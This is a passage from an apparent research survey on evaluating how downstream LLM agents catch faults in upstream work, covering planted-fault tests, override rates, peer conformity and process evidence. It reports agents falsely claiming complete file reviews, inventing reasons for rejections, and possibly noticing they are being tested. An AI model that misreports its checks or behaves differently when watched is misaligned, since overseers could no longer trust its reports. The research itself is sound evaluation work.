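The judge used its calculator on only 44 of 504 first attempts, and 37 of those stopped because they exceeded an input limit, so the results don't show that calculators make judges worse.

None of the methods rejected a clean input, but the test had only 19 valid clean controls. By the rule of three, zero rejections in 19 is consistent with a false-rejection rate as high as 16%. The other 485 of the 504 distinct inputs were faulty, so an agent that rejected everything would have been right 96% of the time, compared with 91% for the judge without a calculator.

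The checker needed an exact statement of what to compare to get its perfect score. In a separate part of the work, the researchers could faithfully put only 54 of 243 research claims into that form and connect them to evidence. Ordinary software can make these exact comparisons, but most of the claims would still need another kind of check.

### Faults the agent can't see

A planted fault tests an agent's judgment only if the agent can find evidence of it. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, give the example of a research study that lacks a certain file. The missing file is a fault if the approved plan requires it, but not if the plan makes it optional. A reviewer that sees the study but not the plan receives the same input in both cases. However capable the reviewer is, its rejection rate when the fault is present (*H*) must therefore equal its rejection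 rate when the fault is absent (*F*).

Eighteen models also received clean and faulty versions of eight small study packages, one package at a time and without the approved plan. Six of the faults left a contradiction in the package, such as a claim about the outside world that rested only on internal evidence. Between 16 and 18 models flagged each of these. The other two faults left out material that should have been in the package, and few models noticed. Two flagged a missing description of how the study had split its data, and one flagged a missing results file.

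The models didn't call any faulty package clean. When they failed to flag a fault, they either abstained, as their instructions told them to do if they lacked information, or returned no usable verdict. They abstained more often on clean packages (44%) than on faulty ones (22%). A deterministic checker caught all eight faults with no false alarms, but it had the approved plan and the rule for each fault. The test can't give general detection rates because it used only eight pairs, which the researchers wrote.

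An agent may also see evidence of an error only after acting on it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in simulated airline and retail services. In one case, a tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. An agent could discover this by looking up the reservation, but it might tell the customer about the change first. In 44 of the 1,191 runs, the agent relied on the planted fault and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the false information in 17 of those runs and afterward in 27. In those 27 runs, the agent failed to check in time, rather than ignoring a contradiction it had already seen.

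Before counting a missed fault against an agent, a builder should confirm that the agent's input and tools could have revealed it in time. If they couldn't, the pipeline needs a better handoff, and replacing the agent won't help. The builder can test this by rerunning the same faults with the missing document added to the agent's input.

Agents can miss a problem even when the evidence to catch it is available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems, none with planted faults. Agents detected the problem in only a third of the runs, although most runs already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure. The sample includes only failures, so it leaves out cases where checking worked.

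### How many faults does the test need?

If an agent's true detection rate is *H*, the number of faults needed to estimate it within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is about

*n* = 1.96² × *H*(1 − *H*)/*m*²

This is largest when *H* is 50%. A margin of ten percentage points then requires 96 faults, which is a sensible minimum when the builder doesn't know *H* in advance.

Comparing two agents takes more. To have an 80% chance of telling detection rates *H*₁ and *H*₂ apart at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

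*n* = 7.85 × [*H*₁(1 − *H*₁) + *H*₂(1 − *H*₂)]/(*H*₁ − *H*₂)²

For rates of 90% and 80%, this comes to about 200 faults per agent.

If an agent catches every fault, the rule of three limits its miss rate to about 10% after 30 faults and 3% after 100.

The test may need even more clean copies, because distinguishing a false-rejection rate of 2% from one of 5% takes almost 600 per agent by the same formula. This difference matters because 900 sound handoffs would produce 45 false rejections at 5%, compared with 18 at 2%.

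All these numbers assume the faults are independent. Ten edits to one table provide less information than one edit to each of ten tables. For the 553 faults in research papers, the rule of three would put the checker's miss rate below about 0.5%, but those faults came from only two papers.

### Are planted faults easier than real ones?

Planted faults can make an agent look more reliable than it is. For each of 42 chip designs, Mahmud had 12 models review code with a real error made by a code-writing model and code with a planted error that changed a single operation. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real errors (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that planted errors are easier to catch because they change one visible detail, while real errors sit in code that a model generated to look right. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also found that every AI peer-review system it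 tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers.

Planted errors can be hard to catch. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best AI reviewer found only 27% of the errors planted in 115 scientific papers. Sometimes the reviewer had identified an error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

The remedy is to include real errors, either from the pipeline's own history or from repeated runs of the upstream agent. People still have to confirm that each one is an error, and usable examples can be scarce. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested whether a checker catches more errors when it reviews three steps at a time instead of one. On 99 real errors, the estimated improvement was 7 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −1 to 15 points.

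### Faults that are too common or look like a test

In a paired test, half the work is faulty, far more than in most pipelines, which can affect how reviewers behave. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), human annotators missed fewer of the items they were looking for as those items became more common, but raised more false alarms. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets.

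An agent that starts a new conversation for every handoff can't learn from earlier ones how common faults are. An agent that reviews many handoffs in one conversation might, so the builder should mix planted faults into ordinary work at a realistic rate. This is slow, because at a rate of 2%, a test with 96 faults takes 4,800 handoffs. For either kind of agent, the builder must use the real fault rate when estimating how many of the agent's rejections will be correct.

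An agent may also recognize a planted fault as a test and check more carefully. Planted copies should arrive through the same channel and in the same format as ordinary work. Software should hold back the faulty ones after the verdict so that they can't reach a customer. The builder can also look for suspicion in the agent's written reasoning. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a language model read other models' reasoning for signs that they thought they were being evaluated, and agreed with a human annotator in 47 of 50 cases. Such a judge can mistake ordinary reasoning about assessing an answer for awareness of a test, especially when the agent's job is to assess answers. It also can't detect suspicion that an agent doesn't write down.

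### Checking accepted work by hand

People can avoid all three problems by checking a random sample of the work that the agent accepted in normal operation. Any faults they find are real, occur at their natural rate and got past an agent that wasn't being tested. The sample can also reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. The builder should mix in rejected work so that the people checking can't tell what the agent's verdicts were.

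Suppose people check all 108 of agent B's rejections and a random 200 of the 892 handoffs it accepted. They find 30 faults among the rejections and 16 in the sample. Since 16 out of 200 is 8%, the agent probably missed about 71 faults among the 892 accepted handoffs, which gives a detection rate of 30/(30 + 71), or about 30%.

The estimate is less precise for a good agent. For agent A, the same check might find 90 faults among the rejections and two in the sample, giving an estimated detection rate of 91%. But with only two faults in the sample, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 99%.

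## Does the verdict change when the upstream message changes?

A planted fault can show that an agent accepted an error, but not why. The agent may have been unable to work out the right answer, in which case the pipeline needs a more capable agent or better evidence. Or it may have been able to work out the answer but deferred to the upstream message, which is a failure of independent judgment. A builder can tell these cases apart by keeping the task and evidence fixed and changing only the message.

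Each handoff comes in three versions. In the hidden version, the downstream agent receives the task, the evidence, and a neutral placeholder such as "N/A" in place of the upstream message. In the shown version, it receives the real message. In the reversed version, it receives the message rewritten to reach a different conclusion, which changes a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one.

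Gong and colleagues (2026) used this design in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One question asked when the football club Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, and the evidence listed a league win in March 2005 and a cup win in December 2010. The downstream agent correctly answered 2010 when the upstream message was hidden, but answered 2005 when it saw a message that gave that date. Changing a correct answer to a wrong one after reading the message is called an override. The agents gave answers, not accept-or-reject verdicts, but adopting a wrong upstream answer has the same effect as accepting faulty work.

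### How much is a message worth?

The value of a message is the difference it makes to the downstream agent's accuracy:

message value = accuracy with the message shown − accuracy with it hidden

Gong and colleagues measured this value twice, once when the agent had independent evidence, such as source passages or a description of the database, and once when it didn't. The gap between the two is the interaction with evidence:

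interaction = message value without evidence − message value with evidence

A positive interaction means that the message is worth less to an agent that has evidence of its own.

The experiment used 750 items from five benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and the other three test answering questions that require facts from several passages. GPT-4o mini wrote the upstream messages, and five models were each tested as the downstream agent. The table shows the results, in percentage points, when GPT-4o mini was used for both roles.

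| Benchmark | Accuracy without evidence, hidden → shown | Message value | Accuracy with evidence, hidden → shown | Message value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BIRD** | 4.7% → 31.3% | +26.7 | 38.7% → 40.0% | +1.3 | 25.3 |
| **MuSiQue** | 14.6% → 52.5% | +37.9 | 46.2% → 53.9% | +7.7 | 30.2 |
| **2WikiMultihopQA** | 25.7% → 72.3% | +46.6 | 52.4% → 74.1% | +21.8 | 24.8 |
| **HotpotQA** | 33.1% → 67.4% | +34.3 | 72.9% → 67.2% | −5.7 | 40.0 |
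| **DROP** | 14.2% → 86.0% | +71.8 | 63.6% → 86.8% | +23.2 | 48.6 |

The interaction was positive in all 25 combinations of model and benchmark, which is expected because an agent can barely answer without the passages. A negative message value, as on HotpotQA, is more informative. An agent that can freely ignore messages shouldn't become less accurate by receiving them, so a fall in accuracy means that it failed to ignore messages it should have ignored.

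With evidence, the message value averaged −0.6 points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero. The messages corrected some answers and spoiled others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The average would be the same if the agents had ignored every message.

### Overrides in 2,667 solvable items

To count overrides, the researchers first tested what each agent could do alone. They ran every item three times with the message hidden and called it solvable if the agent was right at least twice. With a single run, some items the agent got right by luck would have counted as solvable, and its ordinary failures on those items would later have looked like overrides.

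Agents could solve 2,667 items correctly alone, but the upstream message led them to get 297 of these wrong (11.1%). The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32% for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD, where the agent got 24 of 75 queries wrong that it could write correctly alone.

Like rejection rates, these percentages depend on how often the upstream agent is wrong. In the 21 combinations where the researchers could check, 90% of overrides followed a wrong upstream answer, but the override rate's denominator also includes all the items where the upstream answer was right. GPT-4o mini's override rate on HotpotQA was 13%, compared with 27% in a separate run limited to solvable items with a wrong upstream answer. The 27% figure is a better measure of the agent, while the 13% figure is a better estimate of what that particular pipeline loses.

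Many of the errors that agents copied were on items they couldn't have solved alone. GPT-4o mini received 92 wrong drafts on BIRD. In 84% of these cases, it copied the error and couldn't have solved the item alone. In 9%, it copied the error even though it could have solved the item. On HotpotQA, the shares were 38% and 23%. A planted-fault test would count both kinds as missed faults, but better judgment about messages would help only when the agent could have solved the item.

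The researchers audited all 82 overrides, cases where an agent abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, from four models on HotpotQA and one on MuSiQue. In 77 of them (94%), the agent's new answer was the upstream agent's wrong answer. If the agents had simply been confused and picked at random among five plausible wrong answers, about 20% would have matched. The audit mostly covers one benchmark, but it leaves little doubt that the agents there were copying.

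Stronger upstream models made fewer errors and so caused fewer overrides, but they still caused some. Their wrong messages also sometimes helped. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the messages for MuSiQue, 87 of its answers were wrong. Its message lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 of those items that the downstream agent could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most of the cases where the message helped, Kimi's reasoning contained the right answer and the downstream agent picked it out. This is a kind of independent judgment, but a test that recorded only whether the agent followed the upstream conclusion wouldn't distinguish it from a lucky disagreement.

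### Reversing the conclusion

The reversed messages test whether an agent's answer follows the message's conclusion. Another model, Qwen3.7-max, rewrote each message to support the opposite conclusion while keeping the step-by-step format and most of the cited facts. The table gives average scores out of 100 for agents with evidence.

| | Message hidden | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
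| **HotpotQA, upstream answer right** | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| **HotpotQA, upstream answer wrong** | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| **MuSiQue, upstream answer right** | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |
| **MuSiQue, upstream answer wrong** | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |

In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers tested, accuracy fell when they corrupted a right conclusion and rose when they corrected a wrong one. On HotpotQA, agents scored 90.8 on their own but 57.0 after reading a message that argued for the wrong answer.

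A full rewrite changes the supporting argument as well as the conclusion, so the researchers also tried changing only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it, leaving the rest of a correct argument in place. On MuSiQue, this flipped 12 of 48 right answers from GPT-4o mini and 13 of 51 from DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 3 of 49 from Kimi K2.6. On BIRD, it flipped 1 of 113 answers across the three models. An agent writing a database query may depend less on a stated conclusion because it can work from the structure of the database, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

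### Label, order and second attempt

The overrides might have depended more on how the message arrived than on what it said. Gong and colleagues tested several such explanations.

The downstream agent might defer because the prompt calls the message a teammate's work. To test this, the researchers sent the same wrong messages with different labels, using HotpotQA items that the agent could solve alone. The table shows how many right answers became wrong.

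| Label | GPT-4o mini (64 items) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (64 items) | Kimi K2.6 (70 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No message** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **From a teammate** | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| **From an unverified tool** | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| **No source given** | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| **From a teammate, with an instruction to put the evidence first** | 16 | 7 | 4 |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant, and even the instruction to put the evidence first had no clear effect. For GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, the researchers could mostly rule out differences of more than five percentage points. That is a fairly wide margin for DeepSeek, whose rate with the teammate label was 16%.

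Reading the message before forming a view might also cause the agent to anchor on it. In a second control, the agent answered from the evidence before seeing the message. Its answers still improved when the message was right and got worse when it was wrong. Asking a reviewing agent to form its own opinion first is a common precaution, but it wasn't enough in this experiment.

Finally, a model might change a right answer simply because it reviews the question a second time. To test this, the researchers ran the same two-step review with the upstream message and with a placeholder in its place. On HotpotQA items where the upstream answer was wrong, GPT-4o mini was right only with the placeholder in 34 cases and only with the message in 5. DeepSeek's counts were 9 and 0. Kimi's were 4 and 0, too few to be conclusive. A second attempt alone therefore doesn't explain the overrides.

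The agents always had complete and accurate evidence, which many real pipelines lack, and the tasks had answers that software could score. The study doesn't show how often overrides happen when an agent reviews a long report.

### Does it matter who the message comes from?

The null result on labels appears to conflict with another study from September 2026. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions. They measured how often each model gave up its own answer for a wrong answer shared by all seven of its peers. Models did this 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabeled, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another.

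Peers were grouped in three ways. In the first, the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and labeled the peers Blue or Green, with no further meaning. The second divided peers into AI assistants and humans, and the third into the model's own family and GPT. The color labels produced the largest drop in how often models followed peers from the other group, to 4.2%. Human peers were the exception, since models followed them about as often as unlabeled peers.

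A peer who gave the right answer didn't reliably reduce conformity. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the one correct peer came from the other group. Models also followed wrong peers more often when the prompt described those peers as safety-aligned (19.6% of the time) than when it described them as not safety-aligned (6.2%).

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Gong and colleagues sent one message containing an argument, while Soffer and colleagues showed seven bare answers. A model that sees only an answer has little besides the label to judge it by. The labels "teammate" and "tool" also don't divide agents into the model's own group and a rival one. Finally, the average rise for peers from the model's own group was 3.5 points, which a test that could only rule out differences above five points could have missed.

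Step-by-step reasoning may also matter. When Soffer and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, conformity to unlabeled peers halved to 6.7%, and the group a unanimous majority belonged to no longer had significant effects on average. In Gong's study, step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce overrides. A builder can't assume from either study that labels do or don't matter, but can test this in their own pipeline by running the same messages with its real labels and with none.

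### Repair and harm

An agent that never changed its answer would avoid all overrides, but it would also miss every useful correction. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, therefore measured influence in both directions. Four small open-weight models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw six simulated peers' answers, and answered again. The harmful revision rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that became right.

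When three peers gave the right answer and three gave different wrong ones, the harmful rate was 15.6% and the beneficial rate was 32.7%. Six peers who agreed on a wrong answer raised the harmful rate to 62.9%, while six who agreed on the right answer raised the beneficial rate only to 51.5%. Part of this gap may exist because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons, so a model that couldn't solve a question had little to learn from them.

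The averages combine very different models. Unanimous peers changed 95.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers to wrong ones and 98.2% of its wrong answers to right ones. It followed the peers almost every time, much like Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. Gemma-2-9B's rates were 18.4% and 5.0%, so it usually kept its right answers but rarely accepted a correction.

Barrak counts the repairs and harms described earlier by comparing the downstream agent's answer with the upstream agent's, not with the answer the downstream agent would have given alone. If an agent would have been right alone but copies a wrong answer from upstream, that counts as neither a repair nor a harm, even though the upstream message changed the agent's answer.

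Repair and harm rates are still the right numbers for deciding whether an agent earns its place. If *p* is the base error rate, *r* the share of wrong upstream answers it repairs and *h* the share of right ones it harms, adding the agent changes the pipeline's accuracy by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*h*

When 10% of the upstream answers are wrong, an agent that makes 5% of the right answers wrong must correct 45% of the answers that were already wrong to keep accuracy from falling.

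In Barrak's results, Claude Sonnet 4 had a repair rate of 10.0% as executor and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 1.3%, while both had a harm rate of 0.25%. Barrak concludes that Gemini is a weak corrector. But Claude worked from the plans of all three models in the study, including GPT-4o, which made the most planning errors, while Gemini worked only from Claude's plans and its own. Barrak doesn't say whether the rates are shares of all handoffs or only of those with a wrong answer to repair. If they cover all handoffs, Gemini's rate may be low mostly because it had few wrong answers to repair.

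### When does removing messages pay?

If wrong messages do damage, a builder could try to detect and remove them. Every mistaken removal has a cost, however, because right messages help. Suppose a detector flags some messages, and a share *q* of its flags is correct, which is its precision. Removing the flagged messages pays only if

*q* × (gain from removing a wrong message) > (1 − *q*) × (loss from removing a right one)

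The break-even precision is therefore the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. Gong and colleagues calculated it for BIRD and 2WikiMultihopQA, and the MuSiQue figures come from applying the same calculation to their averages. They also tested a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the message and the evidence and judged whether the conclusion was likely wrong.

| | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
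|---|---|---|---|
| **Upstream answers that are wrong** | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| **Gain from removing a wrong message (points)** | 10.9 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| **Loss from removing a right message (points)** | 20.7 | 18.9 | 25.4 |
| **Break-even precision** | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| **Detector's precision** | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| **Accuracy without → with removal** | 40.0% → 46.0% | 53.9% → 55.3% | 74.2% → 73.0% |

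Removal helped where the detector's precision was above the break-even point and hurt where it was below, though the last two changes are very small. The detector wrongly flagged right answers only somewhat more often on 2WikiMultihopQA (13 of 104) than on BIRD (5 of 58). But only 16 answers on 2WikiMultihopQA were wrong, and it caught seven of them, so most of its flags (13 of 20) were false alarms, as happens with hallucinated citations, which are also rare.

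Sending the flagged items to a different model without the message raised accuracy to 49.3% on BIRD and 61.4% on MuSiQue, which was better than only removing the message. Most of the variation between replacement models on BIRD came from how well each model did the task on its own.

### Can an agent filter bad influence by itself?

A separate detector costs money, and the downstream agent already has some estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. It could keep its answer when that estimate is high and defer to the upstream message otherwise. Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that this can work only as well as the estimate predicts whether the answer is correct.

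If an agent changes its answer after reading a message, the change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. A filter that blocks harmful changes and lets beneficial ones through must therefore distinguish right original answers from wrong ones. In one of Hu's examples, a model correctly says that heat moves from a hand to the ice cube it holds, then reverses its answer after three peers disagree. To block that change, a filter would have to identify the first answer as correct.

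Hu measured how well agents can tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a signal such as stated confidence ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six families of open models, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, averaging about 0.72.

In the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.8. A filter that good could catch 95% of harmful changes only by also blocking about 79% of beneficial ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.89, it would block about 46%. Hu's own confidence filter likewise caught about 95% of the harmful changes but blocked most of the beneficial ones. Adjusting the models' internal activations to make them rely more or less on their own judgment altered how often they changed their answers, but harmful and beneficial changes rose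 and fell together.

Hu's definition counts every change away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even a change to another wrong answer. Even so, the filter still has to identify when the original answer was right. The numbers are less certain than the reasoning because they come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. A model that detects its own mistakes better would have a higher limit.

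The limit also applies only to what the agent already knows. In Hu's experiments, the peers supplied answers without evidence. Hu notes that retrieving a document, running a tool or solving the problem again from scratch can add information that the agent's confidence doesn't contain. Gong's detector was a different model that checked the message against the evidence, so its 92% precision on BIRD doesn't contradict the argument.

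### Senior agents under pressure from a majority

The experiments above used short questions. Xie and colleagues' benchmark, *RI-Bench*, applies the same idea to long documents and to agents in charge of others. It covers the simulated peer review, court and parliamentary committee described earlier. The agent in charge must weigh arguments in the peer review, check claims against a record in the court, and pass on evidence with its limitations in the committee. Eight models played these senior roles in 12,392 runs. In some runs they received only a role and a task, and in others they also received a list of duties. The program chair's list, for example, included overriding a recommendation based only on a vote count.

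In the peer-review task, each of 118 papers came with two sets of four reviews. In the first set, three specific reviews that cited the paper's content supported the conference's actual decision, and one generic review opposed it. In the second set, three generic reviews opposed the decision and one specific review supported it. The paper and the authors' reply stayed the same.

Without the list of duties, the final decision followed the generic majority against the real decision in 457 of 944 cases (48%). That figure overstates the majority's influence, because an agent might have disagreed with the conference anyway. Xie and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the agent saw only the paper, which serves as the hidden condition. It disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, so the reviews accounted for about 17 points. The difference was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for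 GLM-5.3, which went from 25% with the paper alone to 71% with the reviews. Removing all numerical scores from the reviews barely changed the results, so the models were responding to the arguments in the reviews.

The conference's decisions are reference labels, not proof of a paper's quality. Committees make mistakes, and a generic majority may be right. In a pilot check of four papers, two human experts found the lone dissenter's individual points accurate more often than a majority reviewer's. Yet one expert judged the majority's side better grounded overall on all four papers, and the other on three. Below, "right" and "wrong" describe only whether a majority agrees with the conference.

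The published agreement rates show how the list of duties changed dissent from each kind of majority.

| | Dissent from wrong majority, without → with duties | Dissent from right majority, without → with duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 80% → 81% | 2% → 8% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 49% → 75% | 1% → 16% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 53% → 70% | 3% → 13% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 50% → 64% | 3% → 17% |
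| **GLM-5.3** | 29% → 67% | 0% → 0% |
| **GLM-5.3-Flash** | 57% → 77% | 0% → 5% |
| **Qwen3.5-35B-A3B** | 34% → 73% | 1% → 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 62% → 71% | 3% → 14% |
| **All models** | 52% → 72% | 1% → 9% |

Overall, dissent from wrong majorities rose by about 20 percentage points and dissent from right ones by about 8. If we treat dissent as a rejection, *H* − *F* improved from 0.51 to 0.63, but *d′* fell from about 2.4 to 1.9 and the criterion dropped from about 1.1 to 0.4. The instructions clearly made the agents more ready to dissent. The agents also became better at choosing when to dissent if measured by *H* − *F*, but worse if measured by *d′*. Almost all of Claude Opus 5's added dissent was against majorities that were right.

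GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.5 seem to be exceptions, since they dissented far more from wrong majorities and no more from right ones. But the specific reviews supported the conference's decision in both sets, so an agent that always sided with the more detailed review would get a perfect score without assessing the paper. Another version of the test set two specific reviews that opposed the conference's decision against two generic ones that supported it. With the list of duties, Qwen3.5 sided with the specific reviews in 82% of these cases, although it would have reached that decision from the paper alone in only 44%. For GLM-5.3, the figures were 55% and 24%. Preferring detailed arguments is often sensible, but it doesn't show that the agent checked them against the paper.

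As discussed earlier, the program chair matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. With the list of duties, this fell only to 891 of 939, and Qwen3.5 produced 28 of the 48 disagreements. Xie and colleagues didn't hide or reverse the recommendation while keeping the paper and reviews fixed, so their results can't show whether the program chair was deferring.

The parliamentary task has only one version of each inquiry, so it measures what the chair passes on but not how the chair responds to a change. The reports dropped both stated limitations from 47% of the witness claims they cited without the list of duties, and from 33% with it. Some of that difference could come from citing different claims, but the fall was about the same, from 46% to 33%, among claims that a model cited both with and without the list.

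### Errors that agents avoid without objecting

In the court task, one side's lawyers misstated a procedural fact, such as how a lower court had ruled, but the judge had the correct record. The judge agents adopted the false fact in only 2.9% of rulings. Their behavior in the other rulings depended heavily on their instructions.

| How the ruling treats the false fact | Without duties | With duties |
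|---|---|---|
| **Adopts it** | 3% | 3% |
| **Openly corrects it** | 9% | 25% |
| **States the true fact without mentioning the error** | 86% | 70% |
| **Doesn't address it** | 2% | 3% |

Without special instructions, the judges openly corrected the error in only 9% of rulings, while 86% of rulings simply stated the correct fact. Someone counting only visible objections would have wrongly concluded that the judges let most errors through. The list of duties nearly tripled the open corrections but didn't change how often the judges adopted the error.

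A language model assigned most of these labels. Three human annotators examined 15 of the adoptions and confirmed only five by majority vote, so the true adoption rate may be even lower. The list of duties still raised the rate of open corrections by about 15 points according to the majority's labels, but it had almost no effect according to one annotator's.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of the difference between how often a model objects and how often it is misled. Its open corrections rose from 1% to 28% of rulings when it received the list of duties, but its adoption rate rounded to zero with or without the list.

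## Do an agent's reasons and logs show that it checked?

Counting objections can miss a careful agent, so a builder may look instead at how the agent reached its verdict. There are three kinds of process evidence: what the agent opened or ran, what it says it checked, and the reason it gives for a rejection.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| **Files opened and tools run** | That the verdict rests on a document the agent never saw | That the agent read the document closely or let it affect the verdict |
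| **The agent's account of its checks** | A complete review, if the agent admits a gap | That the checks happened |
| **The reason for a rejection** | That the agent identified the real fault, if its reason is about something else | That it would have accepted the work without the fault |

### What agents open and what they say they opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues compared the first two kinds of evidence in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. Software counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention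 that the review was incomplete.

The files also contained planted defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had appeared in a tool's output, and 1.8% of the time when any of those lines was missing. Missing lines in the log are therefore a strong sign that the agent didn't catch a defect, while a complete set is a weaker sign that it did. Even when agents opened every file, they saw less than half of the lines in 17.8% of runs. An agent can also have all the material and still defer, like the agents in the simulated peer review that had the whole paper but followed the majority.

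Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to delegate to subagents led them to open more files, though when a review still had gaps, the report failed to disclose them 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

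These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior, so they don't estimate how often agents overstate their work in general. They are still a good reason not to accept an agent's statement that "I checked all the files" as evidence that it did.

### Rejecting faulty work for an invented flaw

Suppose an upstream agent writes a sales report that says revenue rose 12%, although its table shows 8%. The downstream agent rejects the report for leaving out refunds, but the refunds are on the second page. A planted-fault test would count this rejection of faulty work as a catch, even though the agent never found the error. The upstream agent may add a paragraph about refunds and send the report back with the wrong percentage still in it. The downstream agent would probably have rejected a correct report too, since its objection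 had nothing to do with the percentage.

Right-reason scoring counts a rejection as a detection only if the agent's stated reason identifies the real fault. If an agent rejects 90 of 100 faulty reports but identifies the real fault in only 60 of those, its detection rate is 90% and its right-reason detection rate is 60%.

In a case Mahmud found in the chip-design test, one module had a faulty reset, the signal that returns a circuit to its starting state. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, but they objected to valid syntax and never mentioned the reset.

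Such cases were uncommon overall. Two language models that knew the real defects examined all 1,309 correct rejections in that test. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked the explanations labeled as false claims. The reviewer had named the real defect in 94% of the rejections. Chen and colleagues found the same for 98% of catches in the restaurant task. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. It rejected 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct modules, so many of its catches were probably false objections to modules that happened to be faulty.

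An agent still needs to be tested on the clean copy, even if it gives the right reason for rejecting the faulty one. GPT-4.1 usually found the real fault in a faulty module, and only eight or nine of its 112 catches rested on a false technical claim. But it often invented faults in correct modules and rejected more of them than any other model did, so someone who read only its explanations for faulty modules would wrongly think it was an excellent reviewer.

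The stated reason also may not have led to the verdict. Mahmud's standard format asked for the verdict first, and in 15 responses the model then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Putting the reason before the verdict raised the accuracy of three models by eight points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step didn't help when the verdict still came first.

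Right-reason scoring works only for rejections, and only when someone knows the real fault. A reviewer that accepts an answer has no fault to name, so its explanation is harder to test. In one of Tanveer's examples, the weakest reviewer restated the upstream agent's reasoning in polished language and declared it correct. Graders can also be biased. Mahmud's two main graders agreed on 93% of the explanations, but each rated models from its own developer more favorably.

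### Do judges check the documents or the record?

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) used right-reason scoring to test whether judges examine evidence or rely on a record they receive with it. Each judge acted as a downstream agent and reviewed an answer to a question about which RFC specified an internet standard on a given date. RFCs are the numbered documents that define such standards, and their publisher keeps an exact record of which ones replace others.

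RFC 5321, for example, replaced RFC 2821, an earlier standard for sending email. For each of 48 such replacements, the researchers wrote one faulty answer and three correct ones:

- The **fault** cites the old document for a date after its replacement.
- The **control** cites the new document for that date.
- The **date control** cites the old document for a date before the new one existed.
- The **decoy** comes from a different pair, in which a newer document updated an older one without replacing it, and cites the older document.

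A judge that objects to every old document will catch the faults but fail the date controls. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults and also flagged 43 of 48 date controls.

A judge counted as catching a fault only if it said that the cited document had been replaced. In another part of the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation and objected to all 24 faults, but gave the right reason for 11. Scoring by reason also lowers the false-alarm rate. In the main experiment, three of the four judges objected to about two in five of the controls, but never because they thought the document was out of date.

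With a correct record, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48, so this result doesn't show that the judges read the documents. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The judges could still see the title, date and abstract of both the replaced document and its replacement. The table shows how many of these 24 faults they caught.

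| | No record | Incomplete record | Record labeled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
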